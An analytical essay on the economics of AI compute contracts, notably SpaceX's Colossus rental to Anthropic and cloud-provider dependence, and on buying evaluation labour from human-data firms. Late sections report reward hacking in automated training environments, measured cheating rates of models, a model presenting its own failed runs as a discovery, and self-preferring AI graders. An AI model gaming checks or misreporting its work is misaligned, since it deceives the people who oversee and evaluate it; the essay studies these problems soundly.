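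Under either procedure, the contract must not be easy to manipulate. An index built from a few dozen advertised prices, like the October median for the H100, would be vulnerable because a provider could change its listing without renting out any chips. Completed rentals are harder to fake, but an index of them would still miss the large private contracts that lenders most want to hedge.

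## Depending on a compute supplier that is also a rival

Take-or-pay contracts and futures deal with idle chips and changing prices, but they do little for a developer whose provider wants the chips back. This danger is greater when the provider also trains models, because it can use the same chips to compete with its customer. The developer then risks hold-up, in which a provider exploits a customer's dependence to force terms in its own favour.

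### Which investments create dependence

A standard Nvidia chip in a standard rack creates little dependence. If a customer leaves, it can rent a similar machine elsewhere, and another customer can run its own software on the old one. Other parts of a compute contract are harder to move.

| Investment | Why it is hard to move | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power connection | They stay where they are | The provider, if it built them for one customer |
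| Network layout | It suits particular kinds of work at one site | The provider, if it followed one customer's design |
| Software tuned to one chip family | Engineers must rewrite and retest it for another | The developer |
| Delivery date | Replacement chips may take a year or more to arrive | The developer |

Software tuned for one type of chip ties a developer to that type. Engineers write the small programs that run a model's basic calculations to suit one chip's memory and arithmetic units, and they decide how to divide the model among thousands of chips. To move to a different chip family, they have to redo much of this work and check that the model still gives the same results. The developer can still change provider if several companies rent out the same family, but depends on the provider if it is the only one that does.

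Timing can matter even more. Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and a provider that withdraws at three months' notice could leave a developer that buys this way short of compute for a year.

A contract can shift risk between supplier and customer. Amazon built its Rainier campus to train and run Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Explained*. Building a campus for one customer would normally leave the provider vulnerable, but Anthropic has to pay Amazon an agreed minimum regardless. That protects Amazon and leaves Anthropic with few ways to respond if the service is poor. General Motors was in a similar position with Fisher.

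### SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with his AI company xAI in February 2026, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). SpaceX now owns the chatbot Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude, and the Colossus data centres in Memphis. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, a summary of New York Times reporting, states that Colossus used less than half its computing capacity in 2025.

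The chips stood idle partly for technical reasons. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes delays when SpaceX tried to connect the first Colossus site to two campuses more than ten miles away. The site also had an ageing network and several generations of Nvidia chips. Chips exchange results constantly during training, so a slow link or an older chip can delay the others. A customer using only this site would avoid the long-distance links, so Colossus 1 was probably worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX.

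On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 chips. By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips at two sites, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is about $5.27 per chip-hour if every chip is available all month. An H100 on a one-year contract had cost $2.35 an hour in March, but the prices are hard to compare because Colossus also has newer chips and Blackwell prices doubled that spring.

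Either SpaceX or Anthropic could end the agreement with 90 days' notice after the first three months. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," Musk wrote in a post reported by The Standard. He said he had told Anthropic that SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce, but promised "a reasonable off-ramp".

SpaceX also cited the short notice period when explaining to its regulator why it had not filed the contracts. American companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SpaceX's argument that either side could leave and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, but the claim was plausible during a compute shortage.

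The companies then amended the agreements several times before October.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | About $44 billion to $46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

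The October payment is almost two and a half times the June one, but it covers more capacity, so the price per chip may not have risen. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December. If either company gives notice as soon as it can, the agreements will end between April and June 2027.

On November 11, an X account published what it described as notes from a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts. According to the notes, Anthropic would not extend the arrangement past mid-2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that neither company confirmed this and that no cancellation notice had been reported. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. A week later he said that Anthropic wanted much more, perhaps another 10 gigawatts. Both sides would soon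 be free to renegotiate, so neither had much reason to sound dependent on the other.

### When either side can leave

The 90-day exit clause puts Anthropic at risk when compute is scarce and SpaceX at risk when there is a surplus. The size of each risk depends on what compute Anthropic could get from other suppliers and what terms SpaceX could get from other customers.

In June, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would itself cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or two and a half to four months of payments at the time. Scaled in proportion to the October payments, the estimate would be $7.4 billion to $12.4 billion. The example below assumes $10 billion, spread over the two years or so that would remain, which adds about $0.4 billion a month. The example's other figures are invented.

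| Amount per month | Shortage | Glut |
|---|---|---|
| What another customer would pay SpaceX | $3.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
| What replacement chips would cost Anthropic | $4.7 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Replacement chips plus the cost of moving | $5.1 billion | $2.6 billion |

In the shortage, SpaceX can earn more than $3.1 billion elsewhere, so Anthropic has to take SpaceX's threat to leave seriously. Anthropic would pay up to $5.1 billion to stay, and the new price will be between $3.7 billion and $5.1 billion. In the glut, Anthropic can threaten to leave, and the price will fall to between $1.9 billion and $2.6 billion.

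Much of either change reflects the change in the market price. Hold-up accounts for whatever SpaceX can charge above what another customer would pay, which is up to $1.4 billion a month in the shortage and $0.7 billion in the glut. SpaceX has a similar weakness in a glut, because its chips might sit idle for months before it found a new customer, and Anthropic could use that to push the price below $1.9 billion.

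An agreement that either side can end at 90 days' notice fixes the price only until one of them can leave. SpaceX asked for the notice clause in May, when rents were rising and a short commitment favoured the seller. The later amendments guaranteed Anthropic's supply into 2027 and also guaranteed SpaceX's income, so either company may have wanted them.

An ordinary neocloud takes chips back from a customer only if someone else will pay more for them. SpaceX, as a rival, might also gain if Anthropic ran short of compute and Claude's users switched to Grok. So far, though, Musk seems to care more about the rent. In August he renamed a staff group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" and told employees that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores. The danger to Anthropic would grow if Grok became good enough to attract Claude's users.

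SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion. SpaceX expects revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion in December, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*. Anthropic's full payments would be about 37% of that. SpaceX's other customers include Google, which agreed to pay $920 million a month from October, but SpaceX would need more than three such contracts to replace Anthropic's.

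Anthropic's replacement capacity may arrive too late to help it bargain in early 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that only $4.3 billion of Anthropic's $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments falls due before October 2027. Other contracts will bring new capacity sooner, but if Anthropic is still short of compute in the spring, it will have trouble giving up SpaceX's chips, regardless of what it told the analysts.

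### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's three largest cloud providers. They also own shares in the company, sell Claude to their customers, use Claude themselves and offer competing AI products.

Anthropic warns investors that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). They could also use what they learn about its business from its purchases to compete with it. As distributors of Anthropic's models, they see its prices and could favour their own models. Anthropic also acknowledges this risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

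Companies routinely list possible problems in a prospectus, so the warnings do not show that any of these has happened. But Anthropic does depend heavily on the three clouds. Sales through them made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

Google and Amazon own minority stakes in Anthropic, which weakens their incentive to harm it but doesn't remove it. Google held about 14% of the company in June, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon holds roughly 9%. If Google did something that reduced Anthropic's value by $100, it would lose about $14 on its shares. That loss is enough to discourage Google from doing serious damage for a small benefit, but Google would still profit overall if its own AI business gained more than $14.

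Selling Anthropic's products gives the clouds another reason to treat it well. They sold about $7.8 billion worth in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's fees to its sales partners, presumably mostly these three clouds, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, so a cloud may keep around a third of what a customer pays for Claude. It would lose that income if it let Claude's service deteriorate, and customers who prefer Claude could buy it from another cloud. A cloud might earn more from selling its own model, but only to customers willing to switch.

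Large contracts align interests less than their size suggests. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon the minimum regardless of use, so neither loses that revenue by offering a mediocre service unless it seriously breaches the contract. The prospect of future business, the protection that Klein and colleagues described, is a better safeguard. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google-designed chips from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031, and its payments depend on how much capacity they make available. Google would risk some of those sales by treating Anthropic badly now.

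Owning shares in a customer could also give a supplier control over it, but Anthropic has limited this. It issues its strategic business partners mainly non-voting shares. Amazon has no board seat and cannot own more than 12% of Anthropic.

There is some evidence that rivalry already affects supply, but shortage explains most of it at least as well. *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), a news agency report on a leaked draft of the prospectus, describes Anthropic as struggling to get enough capacity from the three clouds because they increasingly see it as a competitor. But Amazon and Microsoft also had long queues of other customers, and a cloud with no AI products might have turned Anthropic away too. Google agreed to a larger contract that autumn.

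### Several suppliers and several kinds of chip

A developer can protect itself by buying compute from several suppliers, as Anthropic has done. Tom's Hardware lists the chips and exit terms in each of Anthropic's main contracts.

| Supplier | Chips | Contract runs to | When Anthropic can leave | Supplier's other roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium, among others | 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix | Investor, distributor, competitor |
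| Google | Google's TPUs | 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix | Investor, distributor, competitor |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | 2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity not delivered | Investor, distributor, competitor |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | 2029 | At 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Competitor |
| AMD | AMD's MI450 | Not stated | After a serious breach that AMD fails to fix | Possible investor |

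Asset specificity explains part of the pattern. The contracts for Amazon's and Google's own chips are long and firm, as the theory predicts for equipment that few other customers can use. The only contract that Anthropic can leave freely is for Nvidia chips, which many companies want. But Microsoft also supplies Nvidia chips, under a contract almost as firm as Google's. Microsoft may have been able to insist on those terms because it had so many other buyers.

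Spreading purchases across several chip families works only if the developer's software can use them all. Anthropic spent years building a system that assigns each job to a suitable Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD chip at one of its providers. The system reduces dependence, and it also lowers costs because some jobs run more cheaply on one chip family than another.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on one kind of chip and $200 million a year keeping its models ready to run on a second kind (both figures are invented). If being able to switch would prevent a 10% price increase, it would save the developer $1 billion. The extra engineering is worth paying for if the chance of such an increase is above 20% a year, even if the developer never moves any work to the second kind of chip.

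A threat to switch is convincing only if other chips are available. In the shortage of early 2026, even a developer with perfectly portable software would have had no other supplier to move to. Portability is most useful when one supplier raises its price or fails to deliver while others have spare capacity. A developer needs capacity that nobody else can take away to be protected in a general shortage.

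### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic secures such capacity through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power, put up the buildings and run them. Anthropic leases or buys the chips separately and uses the whole site itself.

Anthropic's lease is partial vertical integration. Anthropic owns little of the property, but it has more control over decisions that no contract can settle in advance. If a new model needs more chips than expected, Anthropic decides which other work to interrupt. In a shared cloud, the provider decides who gets any spare machines, and a provider with its own models may choose itself. Grossman and Hart would call Anthropic's power to decide a residual right of control, which it gets by leasing instead of buying.

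The programme also allows Anthropic to commit to buildings and chips at different times. Data centres and their power supply take a long time to arrange, so Anthropic reserves them early and chooses the chips later, when it knows better what it needs. If it overestimates demand, it may have to pay for an empty building but not for the machines, which cost more. Anthropic expects to use the new sites to replace the costly short-term compute it buys when demand is high.

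Most of the partners, including the former cryptocurrency miners TeraWulf and Hut 8, have access to land and power and do not compete with Anthropic. They may still have bargaining power over a customer whose chips are already in their buildings, but they also depend on Anthropic, since few other tenants would want a building designed to its specifications. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, TeraWulf has leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky for 20 years. The long lease protects each side from the other demanding better terms once it is committed, but it ties Anthropic to the site for much longer than its chips are likely to last.

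Anthropic also has to do work a cloud company would normally do. The Indian Express reports that the AI developer has hired construction and supply-chain specialists, helps design the buildings and buys cooling equipment. One partner, Fluidstack, objected to some of Anthropic's designs because power fluctuations might damage equipment. In upstate New York, TeraWulf had to compete for electricians with the builders of a football stadium.

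### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI started out more dependent on one supplier than Anthropic did. Microsoft, its largest outside investor, was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025 and then kept a right of first refusal over new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, in a deal that committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon the following month.

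OpenAI has also announced that it is developing a chip of its own design with Broadcom. In a separate deal, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as it installs AMD's chips and meets other conditions. Unlike Anthropic, whose suppliers own part of it, OpenAI may come to own part of a supplier. The shares would then offset some of what OpenAI pays AMD, although the stake would be too small for OpenAI to control whom AMD supplies.

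xAI built its own data centres before it became part of SpaceX. No landlord could threaten to take Colossus away, but xAI also had no one to share the cost of idle chips with until it found tenants. Renting to rivals solved that problem and created another, because SpaceX now has to choose between the rent and its own models whenever chips are scarce. Even so, it was looking for more chips to rent from others in November 2026. Owning a large cluster had not ended its need for outside providers.

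### When the customer is as large as the supplier

Stigler's specialists are cheaper because they serve many customers. This advantage should shrink as one customer grows, and disappear when that customer is large enough to run an efficient operation alone. Anthropic is a good test because it expected to have more computing power than its supplier SpaceX. Anthropic expected more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026, according to The Indian Express. SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts installed at the end of September and hoped for 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

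Sharing a provider saves much less spare capacity when one customer accounts for a large part of demand. Suppose a provider has 51 customers whose demands vary independently and by the same percentage. If the customers are all the same size, the provider needs only 14% of the spare capacity they would need in total if each held its own. If one customer accounts for half of all demand and the other 50 for 1% each, the provider needs about 50%, because its total demand rises and falls largely with that one customer's.

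It holds less well for chip design. Designing a chip costs roughly the same however many the company makes. If the design costs $2 billion (an invented figure), it adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 200,000 and $1,000 in a run of two million. The largest developers may now buy enough chips to justify designing their own, as OpenAI evidently believes. But Nvidia sells to the whole industry, so it can spread the cost of designing each new generation over many more chips.

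Building its own data centres would also be expensive for Anthropic. Hargreaves Lansdown puts the cost of one gigawatt at $30 billion to $50 billion. Anthropic aims to double its computing power in 2027, and building the extra 3.5 gigawatts itself would cost $105 billion to $175 billion, or half to four-fifths of the cash and investments it expected to have after its share offering. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can pay for construction with money from their other businesses, and they build many of their own data centres.

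Providers also have sites with power already connected, which a customer cannot get quickly just by being large. Anthropic originally looked for bigger sites, but it began considering 200-megawatt ones and later became open to some as small as 50 megawatts. At that size, it would need 70 sites to add 3.5 gigawatts. Even a developer with enough money and enough demand to keep every chip in use might rent from a rival that could switch the machines on a year earlier.

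## Evaluation labour and the problem of specifying the work

A developer renting chips can describe most of what it wants in a few lines, giving the type and number of chips, the network and the dates. A good test of a model is much harder to describe. Specification is how fully a buyer can both write down what it wants and check that the supplier delivered it. A developer can easily ask for the most serious weakness in its model's legal advice, but it has no simple way to tell whether the weakness the supplier reports is the most serious one.

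Drug companies contracted out routine data handling and ran the trials that depended on judgement themselves. An AI developer following the same pattern would contract out grading and decide for itself what to test.

### One job from brief to payment

If a developer wants to know whether its model can do an accountant's work, someone has to write a brief that sets out which parts of the job to test and what counts as success. Accountants prepare tax returns, look for errors in ledgers and tell clients when a plan is unwise. A test of how well the model prepares tax returns gives little information about how well it would advise a client against an unwise plan.

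A human-data company then recruits accountants. The developer can ask for a qualification, a language or ten years' experience. Sacra reports that Surge assigns tasks to vetted workers with the skills a customer names. But a qualified accountant may still write poor test problems, so a trial task is often more informative than a CV.

The accountants then write the tasks. *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, describes the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real jobs from the freelance site Upwork. Each task has a prompt adapted from the client's brief, the input files, and the work the freelancer delivered, which graders use for comparison. The index contains 240 projects worth $144,000, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

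Other buyers pay experts to invent tasks. SemiAnalysis hired 14 specialist data companies to write 206 tasks for its GDPx test (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). One task places the model in a mock private-equity deal with about 2,000 files to search. The buyer can specify the number of files and the time limit, but only someone who has worked on such deals can make the files realistic.

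Graders often work from a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. One criterion might be that a tax return shows the correct tax due. Short coding tasks are easier to grade, because a computer can run the model's program and check the output, but even these tasks can be faulty. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that SemiAnalysis' quality checks flagged nearly half the tasks in a popular coding test as broken. For its own test, SemiAnalysis accepted only suppliers whose first submission passed its checks.

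A rubric can also be clear on every item and still miss something important. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on tasks from their workplace, Epoch. The two best met 65% of the rubric items on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. A rubric would cover that mistake only if its author had foreseen it.

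The human-data company checks its graders by hiding questions whose answers it knows among their tasks. Suppose it gives each grader 20 of these questions and drops anyone who gets more than two wrong. A grader with a 5% error rate would pass 92% of the time, and one with a 25% error rate would pass 9% of the time.

Open-ended work has no answer key, so the company can only compare graders with each other. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If each expert chose between two verdicts and their errors were unrelated, that level of agreement would mean each was right about 82% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of three such experts would raise accuracy to about 92% at three times the cost, but extra graders don't help with mistakes that all of them make.

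Finally, the company pays the workers either by the task, which encourages them to hurry, or by the hour, which encourages them to work slowly. Either way, they have the most reason to be careful about whatever the company checks.

| Step | What the buyer can specify and check | What is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Subject, budget, deadline | Whether the test covers what matters |
| Recruitment | Qualifications, language, experience | Judgement |
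| Task writing | Format, files, time limit | Realism |
| Grading | Rubric items, whether a program runs | Overall usefulness, unforeseen faults |
| Quality control | Error rate on known answers | Errors that all the graders share |

### Deciding what is worth testing

SemiAnalysis bought the tasks for GDPx but chose the fields itself. It picked eleven where it expected the most advanced models to matter most, including chip design, biology and law, and left out government and real estate. Kan and colleagues criticise the practice, in other tests, of choosing fields by their share of the economy. A supplier could follow either rule, but the buyer has to decide which one suits what it wants to find out.

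Ease of checking can distort this choice. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that graders can judge by looking at the result, so it contains a lot of design and video work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found a broader imbalance in 29 public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The benchmarks covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Across all occupations, they covered 924 of 18,797 work tasks, about 5%.

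Mercor sells tests, so it benefits from pointing out gaps, and its map leaves out developers' private tests. Programmers are also among the heaviest users of AI, which is a good reason to test programming first. Still, one would expect this pattern if test-writers preferred subjects with answers they could check.

An outside expert can suggest tests the developer would never have considered. The developer knows how it plans to sell the model and what went wrong during training, and it has to combine that knowledge with the expert's. It can pay the expert for a day's advice even though it can't say in advance what good advice would contain.

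### The fixed costs behind hourly work

Evaluation labour looks like a variable input because a developer can hire 200 graders this month and none next month, without buying machines for them. The human-data company that supplies them, however, has to find, test and train the graders and give them software to work in before it can bill for an hour.

Suppose this costs $1,000 for each grader (an invented figure). That adds $50 an hour if the grader works for 20 hours, but only $2 an hour if she works for 500 hours over several projects. A company with many customers can reuse its graders more easily than a developer that needs a tax specialist twice a year, which is the same advantage that Stigler's shared machine shop has.

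Some of the training is useful to only one customer. A grader may spend days learning one developer's rules on when its model should refuse a request, and that knowledge may be useless on a competitor's project. A developer that changes supplier has to pay for this training again, which gives both sides a reason to keep working together even though their formal commitment is loose.

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts it contracts, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Information. The same article states that Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to *Mercor Raises $750 Million for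 AI Training Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026). A developer that buys human judgement from Mercor is therefore paying for compute as well as for the experts' time.

### Who bears the idle time

Contractors bear most of it. In February 2026, Mercor was paying more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report. That averages about $50 per contractor per day, or half an hour's pay at the top expert rate of $100 an hour. Many contractors have other jobs and may want only a few hours, so we can't tell from the average how many were waiting for more work.

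By November, Mercor claimed to have more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Most of them cannot be working for it at any one time. A neocloud has already paid for any chip that sits idle, but a human-data company spends almost nothing to keep an inactive expert on its list. It can therefore promise a developer a large team at short notice without charging for spare capacity.

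A high hourly rate may partly compensate contractors for gaps in work. Someone who could earn $60 an hour in a steady job needs $100 an hour to earn as much from projects that keep her busy only 60% of the time. If she wrongly expects to be busy 90% of the time, she may accept a rate too low to make up for the gaps.

Projects can end with little warning. According to news reports, Mercor closed a Meta project called Musen in November 2025, on which more than 5,000 contractors had worked. It invited them to join a similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21. Wired reported that a few months earlier, more than 200 people had lost their work rating Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic.

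In 2026, Meta indefinitely suspended its projects with Mercor after a data breach, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, yet Mercor's annualised revenue doubled to $2 billion in the four months to July. Mercor could replace one customer's business with another's, but a contractor who knew Meta's guidelines had no guarantee of a place on the next project.

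Conditions are mixed while the work lasts. Business Insider interviewed more than 60 people around the world who do this kind of work. Some earned thousands of dollars a month, but many found the work monotonous or chaotic, and sometimes morally draining.

In a class action filed in California in May 2025, workers accused Surge of misclassifying them as independent contractors and failing to pay them for some of their training. Former workers for Scale had brought similar claims in the preceding months. These lawsuits contain allegations rather than findings. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation into whether Scale complied with wage law that same May.

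California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show that it does not control how she works, that her work falls outside its usual business, and that she has an independent trade in the same kind of work. A human-data company will struggle to meet the second condition, since grading is its business. The first conflicts with good specification, because the more precisely a company tells graders what to do and monitors whether they do it, the more they resemble employees. Coase noticed the same thing about long labour contracts in 1937.

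If courts required these companies to treat their graders as employees, much of the cost of idle time would move from the workers to the companies. Contractor pay is two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, so if payroll taxes, benefits and paid waiting time added 20% to that pay, Mercor's gross margin would fall by about 13 percentage points, from 33% to roughly 20%, unless it raised its prices.

### A growing market with few large customers

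Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% came from companies that develop AI models. Surge has a similarly narrow base of a dozen or so customers. Scale, the other large supplier, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024.

Mercor's annualised revenue figure of $2 billion is less reliable than the half-year total because it is June's revenue, about $167 million, multiplied by twelve. June accounted for more than a quarter of the first half's revenue. That is impressive growth, but a month of large projects is a poor guide to a year's revenue when customers can stop buying so quickly.

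Losing a large customer would hurt a human-data company less than a neocloud. If a human-data company with $2 billion in revenue and a 33% gross margin lost 30% of its sales, its revenue would fall by $600 million, but it would also pay contractors about $400 million less. A neocloud would still owe nearly everything it had borrowed to buy its chips. Developers can also switch suppliers, since Surge, Scale, Mercor and Handshake offer overlapping services. Some of Scale's customers reconsidered using it after Meta bought a large stake in 2025, according to Sacra. With several suppliers and several buyers, neither side depends on the other enough to be forced into much worse terms for ordinary grading.

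Mercor nevertheless wants a wider range of customers. It told investors that start-ups and large companies outside AI would bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and that developers would account for less than a third of revenue by 2030. Mercor made these forecasts while it was raising money, and developers supplied nearly all its revenue at the time. Its customers already include Citi. *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (Osawa) reports that the company also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to reach Chinese developers.

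The services these companies sell have also changed. When Scale started in 2016, much of the work was labelling images for self-driving cars, which workers could do with little training. Models now handle most simple labelling, and developers want lawyers, doctors and programmers. Surge publishes its own professional tests. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists a best score of 38.3% on one that covers complicated spreadsheets.

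### Training environments

Suppliers have also begun to sell training environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an accounting program with invented company records. The model attempts a task in the environment, an automatic check determines whether it succeeded, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds such environments. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor's chief executive had already backed the start-up.

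Environments replace a variable cost with a fixed one. Suppose an environment costs $50,000 to build and a developer uses it for 100,000 attempts. Judging each attempt then costs $0.50, plus computing time. If experts paid $100 an hour spent half an hour on each attempt, judging would cost $50 per attempt, or $5 million in total. Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. One way to reach those margins is to sell more software and fewer hours of expert work.

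A mistake in the specification does more harm, however, because nobody reviews each attempt. If the check looks only for a balanced ledger, a model may learn to invent an entry that makes the ledger balance, which researchers call reward hacking. A human grader might notice this on the first day. Without one, training would reward cheating 1,000 times if just 1% of attempts exploited the gap.

The best developers have reduced the problem. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. A low rate on these scenarios doesn't rule out subtler forms of cheating. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets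 Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would like, which may differ from what the user wanted. His view is weaker evidence than a measured rate because it rests on his impressions of the model and other users' reactions, but it concerns ordinary requests that prepared scenarios may not cover.

### Bringing evaluation labour in-house

The break-even rule for chips also gives a rough idea of when a developer should employ its own graders. If a contractor earns $100 an hour and the supplier keeps a third of the bill, the developer pays $150. Suppose a comparable employee costs $130 per paid hour, including benefits and management. Employing her is cheaper if she has useful work for more than 87% of her paid hours (130 ÷ 150). If the supplier kept 46% of the bill, the developer would pay $185 and the threshold would fall to 70%.

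A developer would struggle to keep most specialists busy, because it may need a tax lawyer for three weeks and then a marine biologist for two. General graders are easier to keep busy because they can move from one kind of answer to another.

xAI did employ a large team of its own, with around 1,500 people training its chatbot Grok. In September 2025 it dismissed about 500 of them, mostly generalists, and announced that it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold, according to Business Insider. Employing graders gave xAI direct control over their work, but the company still found itself with the wrong mix of skills when its needs changed. The generalists, whom a developer can most easily keep busy, were also the people whose work it needed least as models improved.

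Developers therefore have a stronger case for employing the people who write briefs and decide what to test than for employing graders. These employees learn more about the company's models with each project, and they can be useful between projects. The grading that follows is easier to buy from outside.

### Whether models can replace the graders

Models already grade a lot of work, and at first sight they do it nearly as well as people. In GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. That difference would be small enough to accept for many purposes, since a model can grade an answer for a few cents.

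The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that opened both the model's work and the freelancer's and decided whether a client would accept the model's version. The researchers first adjusted the judge so that, across four older models, it accepted about as much work as human graders did, then used it on two newer models.

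| Model | Accepted by human graders | Accepted by automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Across 240 projects, the judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's submissions, while people accepted 15. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a room, but its 3D model was crude. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and the judge could not use the software reliably.

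The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, and the Center for AI Safety concludes that automated grading is useful for tracking relative progress. But the judge was much better at separating new models from old ones than at comparing the two new ones, and a developer choosing between two versions of its next model needs the second kind of comparison. Human graders accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's work than of GPT-5.5's, whereas the judge's figures for the two differed by only 5%.

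These results date from mid-2026, and newer models use software better. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, on Epoch's own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. The Center for AI Safety argues that an automated judge has the same limitations as the models it grades, so a model that cannot do a job well may also be a poor judge of it.

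A more capable model may not be a fairer judge. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased towards their own answers, and sometimes more biased.

A reader's comment on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, an earlier study of self-preference, suggests a simple mechanism for the bias. To grade an answer, a model in effect answers the question again and compares the results. If it made a mistake the first time, it will probably make the same one again and mark the answer correct.

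Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong. A human grader who catches four-fifths of the errors would miss 6 errors in every 100 answers, and the developer would estimate the model's accuracy at 76% instead of 70%. If the grader were instead a copy of the model that repeated two-thirds of its mistakes, it would miss 20, and the estimate would rise to 90%. Using another company's model as the grader should help, unless the two models learned from similar data and make similar mistakes.

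Developers can combine human and automated grading. Suppose human grading costs $20 an answer and automated grading costs $0.20. Human grading of 10,000 answers would cost $200,000. Automated grading of all 10,000, with people regrading a random 500, would cost $12,000. If the human and automated grades disagreed on 10% of the sample, the developer could correct the average automated score to within about three percentage points. The developer would have to repeat the human check for each new model tested, because the correction that worked for older models in the Remote Labor Index failed badly on newer ones.

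This arrangement needs far fewer hours of human grading, but the remaining hours require more skill. Some graders may be helping to reduce the need for human grading. Wired reported in 2025 that GlobalLogic appeared to be using its raters' work to train a system that could rate answers automatically.

Demand for new tasks is likely to last longer, because a task no longer helps a developer compare models once they can all do it. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The replacement has to be harder, so fewer people are qualified to write it, and the developer may have more trouble checking their work.

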